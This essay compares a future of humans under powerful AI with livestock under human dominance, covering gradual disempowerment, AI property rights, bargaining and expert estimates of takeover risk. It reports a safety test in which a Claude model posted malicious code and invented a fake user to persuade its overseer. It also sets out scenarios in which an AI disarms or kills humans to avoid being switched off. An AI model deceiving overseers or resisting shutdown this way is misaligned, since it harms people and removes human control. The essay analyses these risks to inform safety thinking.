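Disempowerment means that humans lose control of their future, whether or not they survive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without any AI setting out to take over.

Their explanation starts with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do today. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, but the systems also depend on people to function. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Companies have to pay workers, who spend the money on things they want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reasons to educate people and listen to them.

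These reasons weaken if AI can do the work. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and one has humans check every decision, which raises its costs by 10 per cent. Customers go to the cheaper firm, and the careful one must cut its staff or close, even though neither owner wishes anyone harm. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits can also more easily ignore its voters. These losses of economic and political influence reinforce one another, because companies that get rich from AI can lobby against laws meant to protect human jobs.

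Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while the share of the economy they direct shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities, even in a booming economy. Entertainment and pleasure-giving drugs might still be cheap. The paper compares people in this position to "cattle in an industrial farm", which are fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

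The comparison is apt, since farmers crowded their animals to compete on price, not out of dislike. But cattle are better off in one respect, because a farmer has to feed a steer in order to sell it, which limits how badly it can fare. People whom the economy no longer needed would lack that protection. If they owned nothing of value and nobody chose to support them, competition alone would not keep them from starving.

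*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts like this one assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose their influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because people who lose their jobs keep their votes for a time and could use them to tax, slow or ban AI. Kulveit and colleagues think that those who resist will eventually lose out to those who don't. That may well happen if countries act separately, but the few that lead in AI could change it with a treaty, an option chickens never had.

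Conditions could also be far worse than poverty. Researchers call risks of vast suffering "s-risks", and some see factory farming as an example of how such suffering can arise as a by-product. Nobody wanted broiler breeders to go hungry, for instance, but preventing it would have cost money. An AI could cause suffering in the same way if it had a use for beings that can suffer and was indifferent to how they felt.

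Whether humans would suffer as livestock do depends on whether a more powerful AI had a use for them. It might want to experiment on people, or to threaten them in a conflict with someone who cared about them. But an AI with no use for humans would have little reason to keep billions of them alive in misery. So if AI can easily replace human labour, humans are less likely to suffer as broiler chickens do, and more likely to be neglected or go extinct.

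### How humans differ from livestock

Humans can talk, and talking makes trade possible. Humans could gain a lot from trading with ants, but nobody can explain the work to them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, drive pests off crops and look for cracks in foundations, and a colony of a million might work for a few dollars' worth of sugar a day. AI systems already understand human languages, so this obstacle would not arise between them and humans. People sometimes say that AI would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants, but that comparison leaves out this difference in language.

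Humans would still need something to sell. Suppose it takes 20 units of energy a day to support a person whose work is worth 25 units to an AI. The AI gains 5 units by employing that person. But if a machine can do the same work on 5 units, the AI could use the energy that supports one person to run four machines and get work worth 100 units. It would then gain more by using the energy for machines than by employing the person. If people owned the energy, they could sell it and live on the proceeds, as long as the AI paid for it instead of taking it.

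If AIs own property, they might have reason to pay humans rather than rob them, because an AI that robs humans may fear that a stronger AI will rob it next. The AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) discusses this idea and a difficult case for it, the British settlement of Tasmania. Powerful groups can uphold property rights among themselves and still exclude outsiders, as the colonists there did when they respected one another's property but took the land of the Aboriginal Tasmanians, most of whom died within a few decades.

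The philosopher Will MacAskill wants people to make such agreements deliberately. In an interview with podcast host Rob Wiblin, he proposed training AIs to be very risk-averse, paying them for their work and building institutions that let humans and AIs make credible contracts. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of seizing 100 units of resources and a 50% chance of getting nothing. If it cares only about the average result, it will prefer this gamble to a guaranteed payment of 10. But if it values 10 units almost as highly as 100, it will take the payment. Farmers never had to offer cattle such a deal, because cattle could neither understand nor refuse it.

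A contract needs someone to enforce it. Humans can do that while they hold most of the power. After that, they would have to rely on the AI's character, or on other AIs with an interest in keeping the system going.

People, unlike cattle, can also organise to pass laws, go on strike or shut down data centres. Powerful countries have often ruled weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonies eventually became independent. But the ability to organise could also put people in danger. Farmers have no reason to fear cows, but humans might switch an AI off or build a rival, and that could give it a motive to disarm or kill them.

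Another difference is that humans are making the AI and choose what it learns from and which behaviour to reward, whereas cattle had no influence on how the human mind evolved. AI systems learn from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about kindness, fairness and promises, and most systems now treat people reasonably well.

Rewarding good behaviour may not produce good motives. Hinton warned that training a system to give answers people like doesn't ensure that it pursues the goals they intended. Field reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an example at the same event, from a British government safety test in which one of Anthropic's Claude models posted malicious code to a public software site, then invented a second user to persuade the person in charge that it was acceptable. Chicken breeders had a milder version of this problem when they selected for growth and also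 got lameness.

Humans may also have more in common with cattle than an AI would have with humans. Humans and cattle are both mammals, and a person who sees a calf in pain often feels some sympathy for it. That sympathy has led to welfare laws, although it has not prevented factory farming. An AI might have learned to describe sympathy without feeling any. It could also understand people well enough to manipulate them through conversation, which farmers cannot do with livestock.

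These differences make the future of humans under AI less predictable than the animal comparison suggests. The main reason for hope is that people have a chance to shape AI and bargain with it, and that chance is greatest before AI becomes more powerful than they are.

### Why one historical case is weak evidence

Suppose someone thought the share of dominated species that go on living in large numbers was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Learning that one such species had multiplied would raise their best estimate from one half to two thirds, but their 90 per cent range would still run from 22 to 97 per cent.

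Including pigs, sheep and ducks in the sample adds less evidence than it seems to, because humans dominate all of them. We can learn a lot from these species about how humans treat the animals they dominate, but little about how a more powerful AI would treat humans.

The conclusion also depends on which animals are compared to humans under AI. Chickens multiplied under human dominance, the aurochs went extinct, and humans hardly notice most deep-sea species. An AI might share none of the human traits that produced these outcomes, such as the need to eat.

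A better estimate would draw on direct evidence about AI, including what goals its training produces, how fast its abilities grow and whether people can detect and stop a system that misbehaves.

### Current estimates of takeover risk

Christiano helped invent a standard method of training AI from human ratings and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which Wells (2026) described in *Driverless*. Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that it would be "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would make the important decisions, as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person taking on the US military.

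About a week later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly more than 10 per cent if companies took no precautions that slowed them down. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. His figures are reasonably consistent, since an even chance over three years is about 21 per cent a year if the risk is constant. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) noted that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

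Christiano's definition covers several of the outcomes in the table. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards, but said that a takeover would end human self-determination even if they didn't. We therefore can't use his estimate to judge how likely humans are to live as livestock do.

Other experts disagree with him in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, told Patel that humans will probably lose control to AIs with the wrong goals within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. Erdil doubts this, mainly because he sees only a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI research will speed itself up dramatically in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50 per cent. Surveys up to 2024 typically found median estimates of 0.4 to 5 per cent for extinction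 or a similar loss of power. Their questions covered different periods, they came before much of the recent progress in AI, and nobody has a track record of forecasting events like these.

Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how AIs would treat humans once AIs greatly outnumbered and outthought them. Part of the dispute was over how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem nice. A similar question arises for a calf whose farmer has always been gentle with it, since that gentleness is weak evidence about whether the farmer will later send it to slaughter.
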